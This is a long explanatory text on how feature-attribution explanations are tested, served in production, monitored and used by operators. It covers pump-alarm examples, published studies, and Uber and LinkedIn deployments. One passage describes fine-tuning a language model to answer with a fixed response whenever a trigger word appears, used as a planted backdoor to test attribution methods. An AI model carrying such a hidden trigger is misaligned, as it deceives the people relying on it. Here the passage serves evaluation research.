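Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, were scrambled almost at once. An engineer comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed the change in signs.

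The check also works on tabular data. Suppose a program explains each pump alarm by listing whichever readings are abnormal. For the pump with all three warning signs, it lists the same features as SHAP. If an engineer randomises the numbers in the risk formula, SHAP's scores change but the program's list stays the same, which shows that the program never used the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A method may therefore fail because of the pictures chosen. Passing also proves little, since meaningless scores computed by scrambling the weights would pass too.

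### Repeating the explanation

To test stability, an engineer can alter each reading by no more than the sensor's error and generate an explanation for each altered copy. The test should compare explanations only between copies with nearly equal outputs, because an explanation should stay the same only if the output does. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. Suppose the pump alarm counts vibration above 4 mm/s as high. If the reading drifts from 4.1 to 3.9, the predicted risk drops from 0.70 to 0.20, and the explanation should change.

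LIME and sampled SHAP scores vary from run to run, so *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) first measures this variation across different random seeds and treats it as a noise floor. A difference between two explanations that is smaller than this floor cannot be distinguished from random variation.

A stable explanation can still be false, since a program that always named vibration as the cause would be perfectly stable. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), the method that did best on deletion was not the most stable. Repetition also takes a lot of computing, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) tested faithfulness on 1,000 images but stability on only 100.

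Scores can also change when a team retrains the model. Suppose thermometers A and B always agree. One training run may produce an alarm that uses A, and another may produce an equally accurate alarm that uses B. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature. A ranking with A above B is false for the second alarm. A ranking that changes with the alarm is unstable, and a tie leaves the two features unordered.

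A survey of 77 public data sets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. It recommends averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. But a technician can't use an average over many models to find out which thermometer the installed alarm uses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP scores can also differ between types of model that make the same predictions. A team should therefore test the exact model and explanation method it will deploy.

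### Planting a known rule

None of these tests compares an explanation with a known right answer. Engineers can create a known answer, much as the hint tests do for language models' written reasoning, by building a model with a rule they already know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and compared the explanation methods' scores with the expected scores. The table shows the average squared error for four methods.

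| Method | Weighted sum | Features that interact | Features that cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Shapley values by sampling orders | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 |

No method was best at everything. Some of the error may not be a fault in the methods, because the expected scores came from replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero. For the pump, occlusion gives vibration a score of 0.50 and Shapley values give it 0.35, and which is right can't be determined from the formula alone. The expected answer is clearest in simple cases, such as a feature the rule ignores, which should score zero.

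A test of that kind exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, another attribution method, gave large scores to inputs that could not affect the network's prediction. The average error was 62.9 with the default settings. It fell to zero when Lee and colleagues explained the network's raw output scores and applied a correction that the library had misplaced.

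They also fine-tuned a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. In the version that responded most reliably, occlusion put all of its score on the trigger word, while integrated gradients put only 4% there. In a less reliable version, no method put more than 8% on it.

A team that trains a model on data containing a planted rule should first run the model to confirm that it learned the rule. Otherwise the team may blame the explanation for the model's mistake. Handwritten networks avoid this problem, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes tools that turn a simple program directly into a network's weights. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that a list of rules without a network can test only methods that need just inputs and outputs.

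### When methods disagree

Many engineers run several methods and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and whether their scores were positive or negative. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

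The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The table applies them to the pump's two sets of Shapley values. Where a measure requires choosing how many top features to count, the table uses two.

| Measure | What it calculates | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features found in both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Share found in both lists at the same position | 1/2 |
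| Sign agreement | Share found in both lists with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/2 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

They then compared six methods on four data sets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For a news classifier, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

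To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, the researchers showed pairs of explanations to 25 participants, about half from universities. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and a method that multiplies gradients by inputs 7% of the time. In about a third of their reasons, they cited a method's theory or publication date, and in another third they said one explanation matched intuition better. Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% guessed or did not know what to do, comes from these 14 people.

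Choosing the more intuitive explanation can hide a fault, and agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is true to the model. *XALIGN* (2026) reasonably treats agreement among three methods as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but the methods can share a weakness, such as relying on unrealistic inputs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also shows that developers can train a model to make methods agree more.

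When explanation methods conflict, an engineer should first check that they explain the same output against the same reference. If they do, the engineer can change the disputed feature and rerun the model. One of the data scientists described two explanations of a loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. Rerunning the model with the bankruptcy removed from the application would show which way it affected that refusal.

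### What scores cannot guarantee

Running the model also avoids a limitation of SHAP and integrated gradients that more computation can't fix. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

Consider two invented models that use only vibration. The pump is at 8 mm/s and the reference is 2 mm/s.

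| | Risk at 2 mm/s | Risk at 7 mm/s | Risk at 8 mm/s | Risk at 9 mm/s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A complete method must give vibration a score of 0.50 (0.60 − 0.10) in both models. But slightly less vibration lowers the risk in model A and raises it in model B, so an engineer can't tell from the score which to expect.

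The theorem extends this to many features. Any score and any behaviour near the case can occur together in some model. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether a small increase in the feature raises the output, lowers it or has no effect.

This result depends on two conditions. First, the feature must vary over a range, and the reference must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the model must come from a family, such as neural networks, that can take almost any shape outside that neighbourhood. The original pump alarm meets neither condition, since its features are yes/no and its formula is fixed.

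The theorem covers the worst case, so real models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better on images.

The scores are still reliable for linear models, and gradients are still reliable for sufficiently small changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a further limit on scoring correlated features one by one, but also finds that scoring them in groups can work. Engineers can always run the model, and testing one specific change takes a single run. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of models whose output was sensitive to small changes, with no false alarms, provided that the output could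 not change too steeply.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what an explanation of one case reveals about a model's predictions for others. If the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, SHAP scores rule out no pattern of predictions on any finite set of other cases. If the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, the scores rule out some patterns. Ordinary counterfactuals have the same weakness, but a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative, because every closer input must keep the original prediction. This strict standard counts only what a reader can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can still help with debugging. The results give engineers a reason to limit a model's complexity and tell users the limit.

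### A test plan before release

Suppose the plant replaces its formula with a neural network that uses measured vibration, temperature and days since the last service. The operator will see the top reason from SHAP and, when it applies, a message that the alarm depends on the temperature reading. The team first writes down which output it is explaining and which reference it uses, then runs these tests on 300 past alarms that showed the message. The pass marks are invented and meant only as starting points.

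| Test | What the team does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Add up the SHAP scores | Within 1% of the difference in risk |
| Planted rule | Train a similar network on made-up data where only vibration matters, and confirm that it ignores the rest | The other two features score no more than the noise floor |
| Randomised weights | Explain the same alarms with a randomised network | The scores change by much more than the noise floor |
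| Repetition | Explain each alarm 20 times, with new seeds and with readings altered within sensor error | The top reason is the same at least 19 times, wherever the risk barely changes |
| Deletion | Replace the top-ranked reading with its reference value, then repeat with a second realistic reference | The risk falls further on average than for a randomly chosen reading, with both references |
| Direct check | Run the network with a normal temperature | The alarm stops in all 300 cases |

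If the direct check succeeds 300 times out of 300, the team can be 95% confident that the message is wrong in fewer than about 1% of similar cases. If an alarm fails the repetition test, it should appear without a top reason. The team should repeat the plan whenever it changes the network, the explanation software or the reference.

An explanation could pass these tests even if the network is wrong about the pumps. If technicians had recorded the wrong faults for years, the network would learn their mistakes, and SHAP could describe the result faithfully. Past alarms also don't cover conditions the plant has never experienced. The tests may also miss a model built to produce misleading explanations. Only the acceptance test with operators can show whether they measure the casing when they see the message.

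## Running explanations in a production system

Producing the pump operator's message takes only one extra run of the model. Suppose the plant connects more sensors, until the model has 30 features. A technician who wants the full SHAP scores opens a separate screen and waits while the software calculates them.

### One request, step by step

*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reference architecture for software that serves explanations. A reference architecture is a reusable plan of the parts a system needs and how they connect. This one has five components, and the table follows the technician's request through them.

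| Step | What the software does | Component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When the alarm sounds, saves the readings, risk, time and model version under an identifier | Data services |
| 2 | When the technician clicks on the alarm, sends a request with that identifier | User interface services |
| 3 | Checks that the technician may see the explanation, then looks for a stored copy | Orchestration and governance |
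| 4 | If there is no copy, fetches the readings and reference cases | Data services |
| 5 | Loads the version of the model that raised the alarm | Model services |
| 6 | Calculates the scores | Explanation services |
| 7 | Displays the result and stores it | User interface and data services |

In step 3, the software has to check permission before it looks for a stored copy, or someone without permission could see an explanation that a colleague had requested earlier. It also has to file each copy under the model version, reference cases and settings as well as the alarm's identifier. Otherwise the screen may show an old explanation next to a new model's output.

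Labarta and colleagues want such a system to be scalable, responsive, traceable and adaptable. A scalable system can handle more requests and more kinds of user, and a responsive one answers quickly enough to keep up with the user. Traceability means that a team can reconstruct which model, data and settings produced an explanation. Adaptability means that the team can add or replace a method without stopping the system. The components exchange messages in fixed formats, so a team could replace SHAP without rewriting the user interface.

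They applied the plan to SemanticLens, a tool for looking inside image models. A developer types a word such as "pasta", and the tool finds the parts of the network that respond to it. The developer can also weaken one of those parts to see whether a prediction changes. In one example, a medical model misclassified a picture of a melanoma because the word "regular" appeared on it. Suppressing a part of the network that responded to text restored the correct answer.

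SemanticLens does its slowest step in advance, calculating what each part of the network responds to and storing the results. A search then only has to convert the typed word into numbers and compare them with the stored ones. This works because the network's parts exist before anyone searches. An explanation of a pump alarm can't be prepared this way, because nobody knows the readings behind the alarm in advance.

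Labarta and colleagues built a working tool this way, but they did not measure its response times or how it performs with many users. They also built only one system and have not tested whether the plan helps other developers. Their published search request contains the query, an identifier for the network and the name of the model that performs the search. Unless the team changes the identifier at every retraining, an auditor could not tell from a log of these requests which version of the network answered.

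### The time budget

A sampling method that tries 2,000 combinations of features, and fills in the missing features from each of 100 reference cases, runs the model 200,000 times. At 10 microseconds a run, that takes 2 seconds. Labarta and colleagues cite human-computer interaction research which found that a system must respond within about one second to avoid interrupting a user's thoughts. If fetching data, checking access and drawing the screen take 0.2 seconds, 0.8 seconds remain for the calculation, enough for 80,000 runs.

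| Remedy | Time to calculate one explanation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Try 800 combinations instead of 2,000 | 0.8 seconds | Sampling error grows by about 60% |
| Use 40 reference cases instead of 100 | 0.8 seconds | A smaller group may represent normal pumps badly |
| Divide the runs among four processors | 0.5 seconds | The plant pays for more hardware |
| Use the exact algorithm for trees | About 0.3 seconds for one large model | The model has to consist of trees |
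| Calculate in advance | None, only the time to fetch the result | The team must know the cases beforehand |
| Explain only flagged cases | Still 2 seconds | The wait is no shorter, though the total cost falls |

Yang (2021), an engineer at LinkedIn, reports in *Fast TreeSHAP* that explaining 20 million cases for a model with 400 trees can take 15 hours on a server with 100 processor cores. If the cores share the work evenly, each case takes one core about 0.27 seconds. A person would hardly notice that delay for a single explanation, but a marketing team that needed all 20 million would have to wait most of a day.

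Yang's first new algorithm is about 1.5 times as fast as the standard one and needs no more memory. The second is about 2.5 times as fast, because it calculates in advance everything that depends only on the trees. This preparation saves time overall once there are more than about 2^(D+1)/D cases, where D is the depth of the trees, which is 205 cases at a depth of 10 and 2,341 at a depth of 14. A team that keeps the same model for several weeks can reuse the stored results for every new case.

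Total compute time can rule out a method even when each explanation is fast. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) measured SHAP at about 33 milliseconds per case, which is fine for a single request. A lender explaining a million decisions a day would need about nine hours on a graphics processor with SHAP, but under two minutes with the gradient-based method the paper proposes. With the 2-second sampling method, the lender would need 23 processors running around the clock.

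Explaining only the 1% of cases that a model flags would reduce the computing time to less than six hours on one processor. But the plant would then have no explanation of the model's prediction for a pump that failed without an alarm, which may be the case that most needs investigating. The plant can solve this by saving the inputs and model version for every prediction and calculating the missing explanations on request.

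Saving a model's inputs and outputs doesn't have to slow it down. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that writes each input and output to a local disk and uploads them in the background. In tests on several kinds of machine, processor and memory use changed by less than 1%.

### What changes after release

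*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes a LinkedIn tool whose models the company retrains every month. Each retraining can change the reasons for a prediction, as in the earlier example of two thermometers that always agree. A technician who reopens last month's alarm and recalculates the scores may see a different top reason for the same readings, even if the predicted risk is unchanged.

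A technician who wants to know why the alarm sounded needs the stored explanation or a new one from the model that raised the alarm. If the question is how the current model would treat the same readings, the technician needs a new explanation, labeled as coming from the current model.

A team can check for such changes before releasing a retrained model by explaining the old and new versions' predictions for the same set of past cases. If the reference cases and settings are also the same, any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the model. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends a similar check of whether SHAP rankings hold when the model is trained on data from different periods.

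Reference cases also go out of date. Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the risk for each degree of casing temperature, and the reference cases come from January, when casing temperature averaged 40°C. In July it averages 55°C. A pump at 60°C gets a temperature score of 0.20 against the January cases but 0.05 against the July ones. If the plant keeps the January cases, temperature will look important in nearly every summer alarm.

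Automatically updating the reference creates a different problem. If every pump in the plant slowly wears out and runs hotter, the recent average rises too, so temperature scores stay near zero despite the wear. Plant staff should probably choose the reference cases deliberately, perhaps one set per season from pumps that technicians have inspected, and give each set a version number.

If an explanation is stored without these details and a new calculation gives different scores, nobody can tell whether the model, the reference, the software or the random sample changed. The solar forecasting workflow records the data versions, code, software versions, random seed and complete results of every run. A system that shows explanations to people should also store the exact words they saw. For 30 features, all of this might take about a kilobyte per explanation, or a gigabyte for a million, so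 saving space is rarely a good reason to leave something out. The law may also require lenders and providers of high-risk systems to keep such records.

The log also needs to contain the inputs in the form the model received. Nigenda and colleagues found that almost half of their customers added their own code to convert the logged data, for instance because requests were compressed or lacked a transformation the model relied on. A plant that saves only the raw sensor messages also needs to keep the matching version of the conversion code. Otherwise, it may explain an input the model never received.

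### Monitoring with attributions

A company may not learn for months whether its predictions were right. Meanwhile, it can compare the average attribution scores on live data with those on the training data, and investigate if the ranking of features changes. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains how its service does this:

NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)

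Here a(f) is a feature's score on the training data, fᵢ is the feature in position i of the training ranking, and f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking. The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same, and the service raises an alert if the result falls below 0.90. In AWS's example, a college admissions model has training scores of 0.70 for an exam, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. On live data the order reverses, and the result is 0.69.

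Suppose the pump's average training scores were 0.35 for vibration, 0.25 for temperature and 0.05 for service. If temperature overtakes vibration, the result is 0.93, which does not trigger an alert. If vibration falls to third place, the result is 0.86, which does. The formula uses only the order of the features from the live data, so vibration's average live score could double without changing the result.

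This kind of monitoring can find real faults. At Uber, one team discovered that a feature which had been irrelevant in training had become dominant in production, which led to a repair of the data pipeline. But attributions describe what the model does with its inputs, and a model can become less accurate while doing the same thing as before. If the plant switches to cheaper bearings that fail at lower vibration, the same readings produce the same predicted risk and the same attributions, and the problem becomes apparent only when bearings fail. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that its method cannot detect such a change without the true outcomes. The hospital monitoring described earlier avoided the problem because the true outcomes were soon known.

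Attribution monitoring can also miss changes in the inputs. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to the inputs of two kinds of tree model and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. On one artificial data set, a model's AUC fell by about 10 percentage points while its top five features stayed in the same order. When they shifted age and race in reoffending data, the share of people in the protected group whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70%, but the SHAP explanations remained largely stable.

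The opposite error also occurred. In a test on consumer spending data, AUC fell only from 87% to 86.55%, but just one of the top three features kept its position. The same three features were still at the top, so the other two had swapped places. Zafar and colleagues counted matching positions, so a swap between two features with nearly equal scores counts as much as a swap between two with very different scores. The AWS formula largely avoids this problem, because swapping features with nearly equal training scores barely changes the result.

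Some changes in attributions are normal. A solar plant's forecasts depend on different inputs in winter and summer, so the solar forecasting workflow examines importance separately by season and sky condition. Frequent checks also add false alarms. An hourly check with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time will produce between one and two a week on average.

Zafar and colleagues propose combining attributions with other signals, such as a simple decision tree that imitates the model, and raising an alert if any of them changes. Their system raised an alert in all 22 tests, including some where accuracy was almost unaffected. But the data had changed in every test, so they didn't measure how often the system raises an alert when the data hasn't changed. They acknowledge that people may tire of the alerts. An attribution alert is therefore better as a prompt to check the sensors and data pipeline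 than as a reason to retrain the model automatically.

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, it did the same with Clarify, the companion service that calculates the attributions, and plans no new features for either. Existing customers can keep using both services, but new ones have to build their own setup from other tools, and AWS's suggestions include the open-source SHAP software.

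### What an explanation gives away

An explanation contains information about the model, and sometimes about the people in its data. Suppose a lender's model is a weighted sum of ten features, and the lender sends each applicant exact scores. Each score is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ the applicant's value and x′ᵢ the reference value. Two applicants compare letters. Their incomes differ by €1,000 and their income scores by 0.02, so the weight is 0.02 per €1,000. If they differ on all ten features, two letters are enough to work out all ten weights. From the model's outputs alone, they would need eleven cases.

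With the weights, the applicants can also calculate the reference values. Averages over thousands of people reveal little about anyone, but if the lender used one past customer as the reference, the applicants can work out that customer's entire record from the two letters. A more complicated model is harder to reconstruct, but a list of exact scores still usually reveals more than a single output does.

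Counterfactuals show where the model changes its decision. A fraudster who collects enough of them can work out which false figures are just enough to get approved. Some counterfactual methods also return a real past case, as displays of similar cases do by design. This is harmless when the cases are about pumps, but a hospital that shows a doctor similar patients may be disclosing their records, since a rare combination of age, illness and treatment can identify someone even without a name.

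Even the fact that a person's record was in the training data can be sensitive, for example if all the data came from one addiction clinic. Models often fit the records they learned from more closely than new ones, and detailed explanations may make that difference easier to detect.

Labarta and colleagues propose an architecture whose governance component can check users' identities, limit how many requests they make and record what they saw. It might give developers full access and end users a selection. But they concede that the plan offers limited guidance on security and privacy. A lender can reduce the risk by limiting the number of "what if" questions, using an averaged reference and giving applicants a few reasons in words instead of exact scores. It can't withhold the reasons altogether, because applicants are legally entitled to them. The stored explanations also need protection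 because they contain the same personal data as the predictions.

### Deployments at Uber and LinkedIn

Uber runs its models on a shared platform called Michelangelo, which it reports has more than 5,000 models in production and serves 10 million predictions a second at peak. *Enabling Deep Model Explainability with Integrated Gradients at Uber* (2025) describes how engineers added explanations to the platform. Michelangelo stored models in a format that was efficient for predictions but couldn't be used to compute gradients, so the engineers had to save the original version of each model as well, along with its reference input. They also had to handle categories that appeared only after training, which could make the calculation crash or return invalid scores.

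Dividing the work among many processors cut the running time by more than 80% in some cases. Even so, in October 2025 the explanations ran only in batches and in notebooks, where engineers investigate individual predictions by hand. Uber was still exploring how to provide them alongside live predictions. Integrated gradients typically need at least 20 gradient calculations per case, so explaining every prediction at peak would take at least 200 million calculations a second. Uber does not report how many predictions it explains.

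*CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes software that LinkedIn used to turn attribution scores into sentences for sales staff. A model predicts which customers will buy more, and a method such as SHAP or LIME scores its features, which have names like "job_view_s4". Data scientists group related features by hand and write a template for each group. The software fills in the values, producing sentences such as "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." It ranks each sentence by the highest score among its features and drops sentences that largely repeat a higher-ranked one. Using the highest score instead of the sum prevents a group from reaching the top just because it contains many features.

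Sentences in the first version confused some readers. Sales staff couldn't tell, for example, whether a change in "distinct countries of job posts" referred to the countries where viewers lived or where employers were looking for candidates. The data scientists went through the sentences with them and rewrote the unclear ones. By the end of 2020, the system covered more than three million customer accounts and over 5,000 sales representatives.

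LinkedIn tested the system on real sales. For each representative, Yang and colleagues randomly chose which accounts would show alerts with explanations. Over three months, 17.0% of sales opportunities for one product led to a larger purchase with the alerts, compared with 14.0% without them. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.084). A later test by Jena and colleagues lasted six months and had about 4,500 accounts in each group. Renewal sales, measured against their targets, were 8.08% higher for accounts that showed scores with explanations.

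Both tests compared showing a prediction and its explanation with showing neither, so the predictions alone might have produced the whole gain. Each representative also handled both kinds of account and may have moved effort from the accounts without scores to those with them, which would exaggerate the benefit to the company. In a focus group, sales staff had said that scores alone might not be the most helpful and that they needed the reasons to act. Testing that would have required a third group of accounts with scores but no reasons.

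## What operators do with explanations at work

LinkedIn's sales figures don't measure whether anyone read the explanations or how they interpreted them. Researchers have to study that directly with the people who do the work. They have done so in control rooms, security centres, hospitals and chip factories, mostly with small groups and often with a prototype instead of a live system.

### Forecasts in copper and pulp plants

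Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting dashboard with 14 control-room operators. Eight worked in copper mining, where a neural network predicted the copper concentration in flotation, a process that uses air bubbles to separate copper minerals from ground ore. The other six worked in pulp making, where a network predicted Kappa, a measure of how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) remains in the pulp. An adjustment can take hours to affect Kappa, so a forecast gives operators time to act.

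The dashboard showed the forecast, the accuracy of past forecasts, the sensor readings, and a matrix of how much weight the network gave to each sensor. Most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance. It helped them decide which sensors to look at first, but those who knew little about AI commonly took a high score to mean that the sensor was causing the predicted change. They were therefore confused to see Kappa listed as an important feature for predicting Kappa, since it made no sense as a cause of its own change. The score did make sense for a forecast, because in a slow process the latest value is a good guide to the next one.

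Operators normally think of the plant in terms of cause and effect, because their job is to change things. An operator who reads a model's explanation as causal could waste hours adjusting something that is only correlated with the outcome.

At the copper plant, the matrix also included variables such as the day of the month, and operators could not see why the model used them. The date has no physical effect on the ore, so it may stand in for something the sensors don't record.

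Most of the 14 also thought that the model adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results. A few believed it could act on the plant directly, for example by changing the dose of a chemical. Both plants already have automatic controllers that make such adjustments, which probably explains the mistake. Zhang and colleagues warn that this belief may make operators passive.

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether operators used the explanations by covering a forecast with a sheet of paper and asking them to predict it from the rest of the screen. They report that only two of seven pulp operators and two of six copper operators relied on the importance scores, although these totals don't match the stated group sizes of six and eight. The others checked the sensors they trust and judged where the process was heading,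 as they do on any shift.

All eight copper operators struggled to find the right information. It took several follow-up questions to establish that the dashboard lacked sensors they normally use. To compare the sensors it did include, operators had to scroll between charts and remember the values, whereas their usual system lets them plot several readings together.

The covered forecast is also an imperfect test of understanding. Operators were supposed to predict the model's output, but most predicted how the process would behave. If the model is accurate, the two answers will be similar, so an operator can pass without understanding the explanation. The sessions took place in a separate room for safety reasons, so they don't show what operators would do with the dashboard while running the plant.

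### Anomalies in a power plant

Similar-looking scores were much more popular at the Boxberg power plant in Germany. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for finding anomalies in ten years of data from one of the plant's units. They trained a neural network called an autoencoder to reproduce sensor readings from periods of normal operation. When something unusual happens, the network's output differs from the actual readings. Each sensor's contribution to the anomaly is this difference for that sensor, added up over the period.

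If the differences, on a common scale, are 6 for a coal mill's motor current, 3 for its outlet temperature and 1 for its air flow, a chart shows contributions of 60%, 30% and 10%. In September 2023, the team interviewed five control-room and field operators, whose experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. All five gave this kind of chart the highest rating, because they could use it to decide where to send a field operator. Someone has to inspect the equipment in any case, since operators can't hear a strange engine noise from the control room.

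The difference in task probably explains most of the difference in response.

| | Copper and pulp plants | Power plant |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Forecasts a value | Flags readings that are not normal |
| What a high score means | The forecast relies heavily on this sensor | This sensor is far from its expected value |
| What the operator has to decide | What to adjust | Where to send someone |
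| How operators first saw the scores | They described the screen before anyone explained it | Researchers presented the dashboard to the group |

Mistaking a score for a cause also does less harm at the power plant. An operator who thinks the motor current caused the anomaly will still send someone to the right mill, and that person can look for the real cause. The scores can occasionally point to the wrong place because the network calculates each expected value from all the readings, so one extreme reading can distort the expected values of healthy sensors.

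The last row of the table may also account for some of the difference. Asking people to describe an unfamiliar screen reveals misunderstandings that a presentation would clear up or hide.

High ratings also don't show that the operators would find faults faster. None of them used the dashboard to find a live fault. They saw old data in interviews of about 15 minutes and gave their ratings to the team that developed the dashboard.

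### Alerts in security centres

A security operations centre monitors an organisation's computer networks for attacks. Its analysts have to decide quickly which alerts are real, and there are far too many to examine closely. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, 62% of which analysts ignore.

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 analysts about explanations of AI alerts. Analysts wanted to see the evidence, such as a sender's address or a known malicious domain, and then what to do next. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature scores during live work. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." They also wanted context about their own organisation, such as whether the same thing had happened before. Finally, they wanted a timeline connecting related alerts, because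 a phishing email and a suspicious login an hour later may be parts of one attack.

Analysts needed different explanations depending on their job. Those who sort incoming alerts wanted a short summary, those who investigate incidents wanted to know how events were connected, and the most senior wanted details of the model itself. EASA similarly expects cockpit explanations to match the user's expertise.

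The researchers also drew a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They based it on coded interview comments about trust and detail, so it summarises opinions and does not measure how analysts respond to longer explanations. More worryingly, participants were willing to accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and well supported. Such explanations could lead analysts to rely on a system that deserves less trust.

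In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov had ten people who worked in or supported a security centre compare two kinds of alert about a network scan. One came from a written rule that detects more than 50 packets of a certain type from one address within a second. The other came from a neural network trained on a public data set, and listed the three features that SHAP or LIME scored highest. One of these features was a packet setting that limits how far the packet can travel.

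The scores gave some analysts new ideas. One said they included "values (features) I never would have thought of checking". But participants felt that the network's alerts did not give them enough explanation or control to make a decision, and they saw no time advantage in either kind of alert. The rule's title named the type of attack, and an analyst could read the rule to see exactly what had triggered it. The three scores listed properties of the traffic, and the analyst had to work out what they meant.

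Many participants also wanted to know how the network worked as a whole. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had assumed global explanations were for developers and had planned to hide such details. An analyst who judges hundreds of alerts from the same model may well benefit more from learning once how it generally behaves than from reading three scores for each alert.

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which showing two explanation methods together confused people. A neural network classified Python files by whether they contained machine learning, so that analysts could decide which files needed more testing. SHAP and LIME highlighted the words that counted for or against each classification, but sometimes SHAP marked a word as strong support while LIME marked it as strong evidence against. The team had hoped that using two methods would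 make the explanations more reliable. The analysts had only the highlighted text, so they could not rerun the model when the methods conflicted, as data scientists can.

The highlighting helped people question the model. One user asked whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in almost any Python program. Such a question is useful to a developer, but going through the highlighted words in every file was a burden for analysts who had to work quickly. Suh and colleagues base these findings on informal demonstrations and don't report how many people took part.

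A doctoral student's interviews with 32 security professionals suggest that AI tools replace many small alerts with fewer cases, each with a lot of supporting information that takes effort to interpret. According to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, professionals also ask whether they could later defend a decision to an auditor. The article is weak evidence, since an AI system wrote it and university staff edited it, but the point about auditors matters for design because a brief reason may be enough to act on when an auditor may want the full record.

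### How well analysts explain their own decisions

People can make good decisions without being able to explain them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six past alarms from the security centre where the analysts worked. Conventional rules had triggered the alarms, and the analysts received no AI explanations. They used their normal tools and had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was real and write down why.

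The 12 analysts judged 60 of the 72 alarms correctly (83%). They gave a reason for 57 of those 60 decisions, but only 22 of the reasons (39%) identified the actual cause. The table shows how many analysts got each alarm right. Its last column adds up to 23, one more than the total given in the paper.

| Alarm | Correct decision | Correct decision and cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | 12 | 8 |
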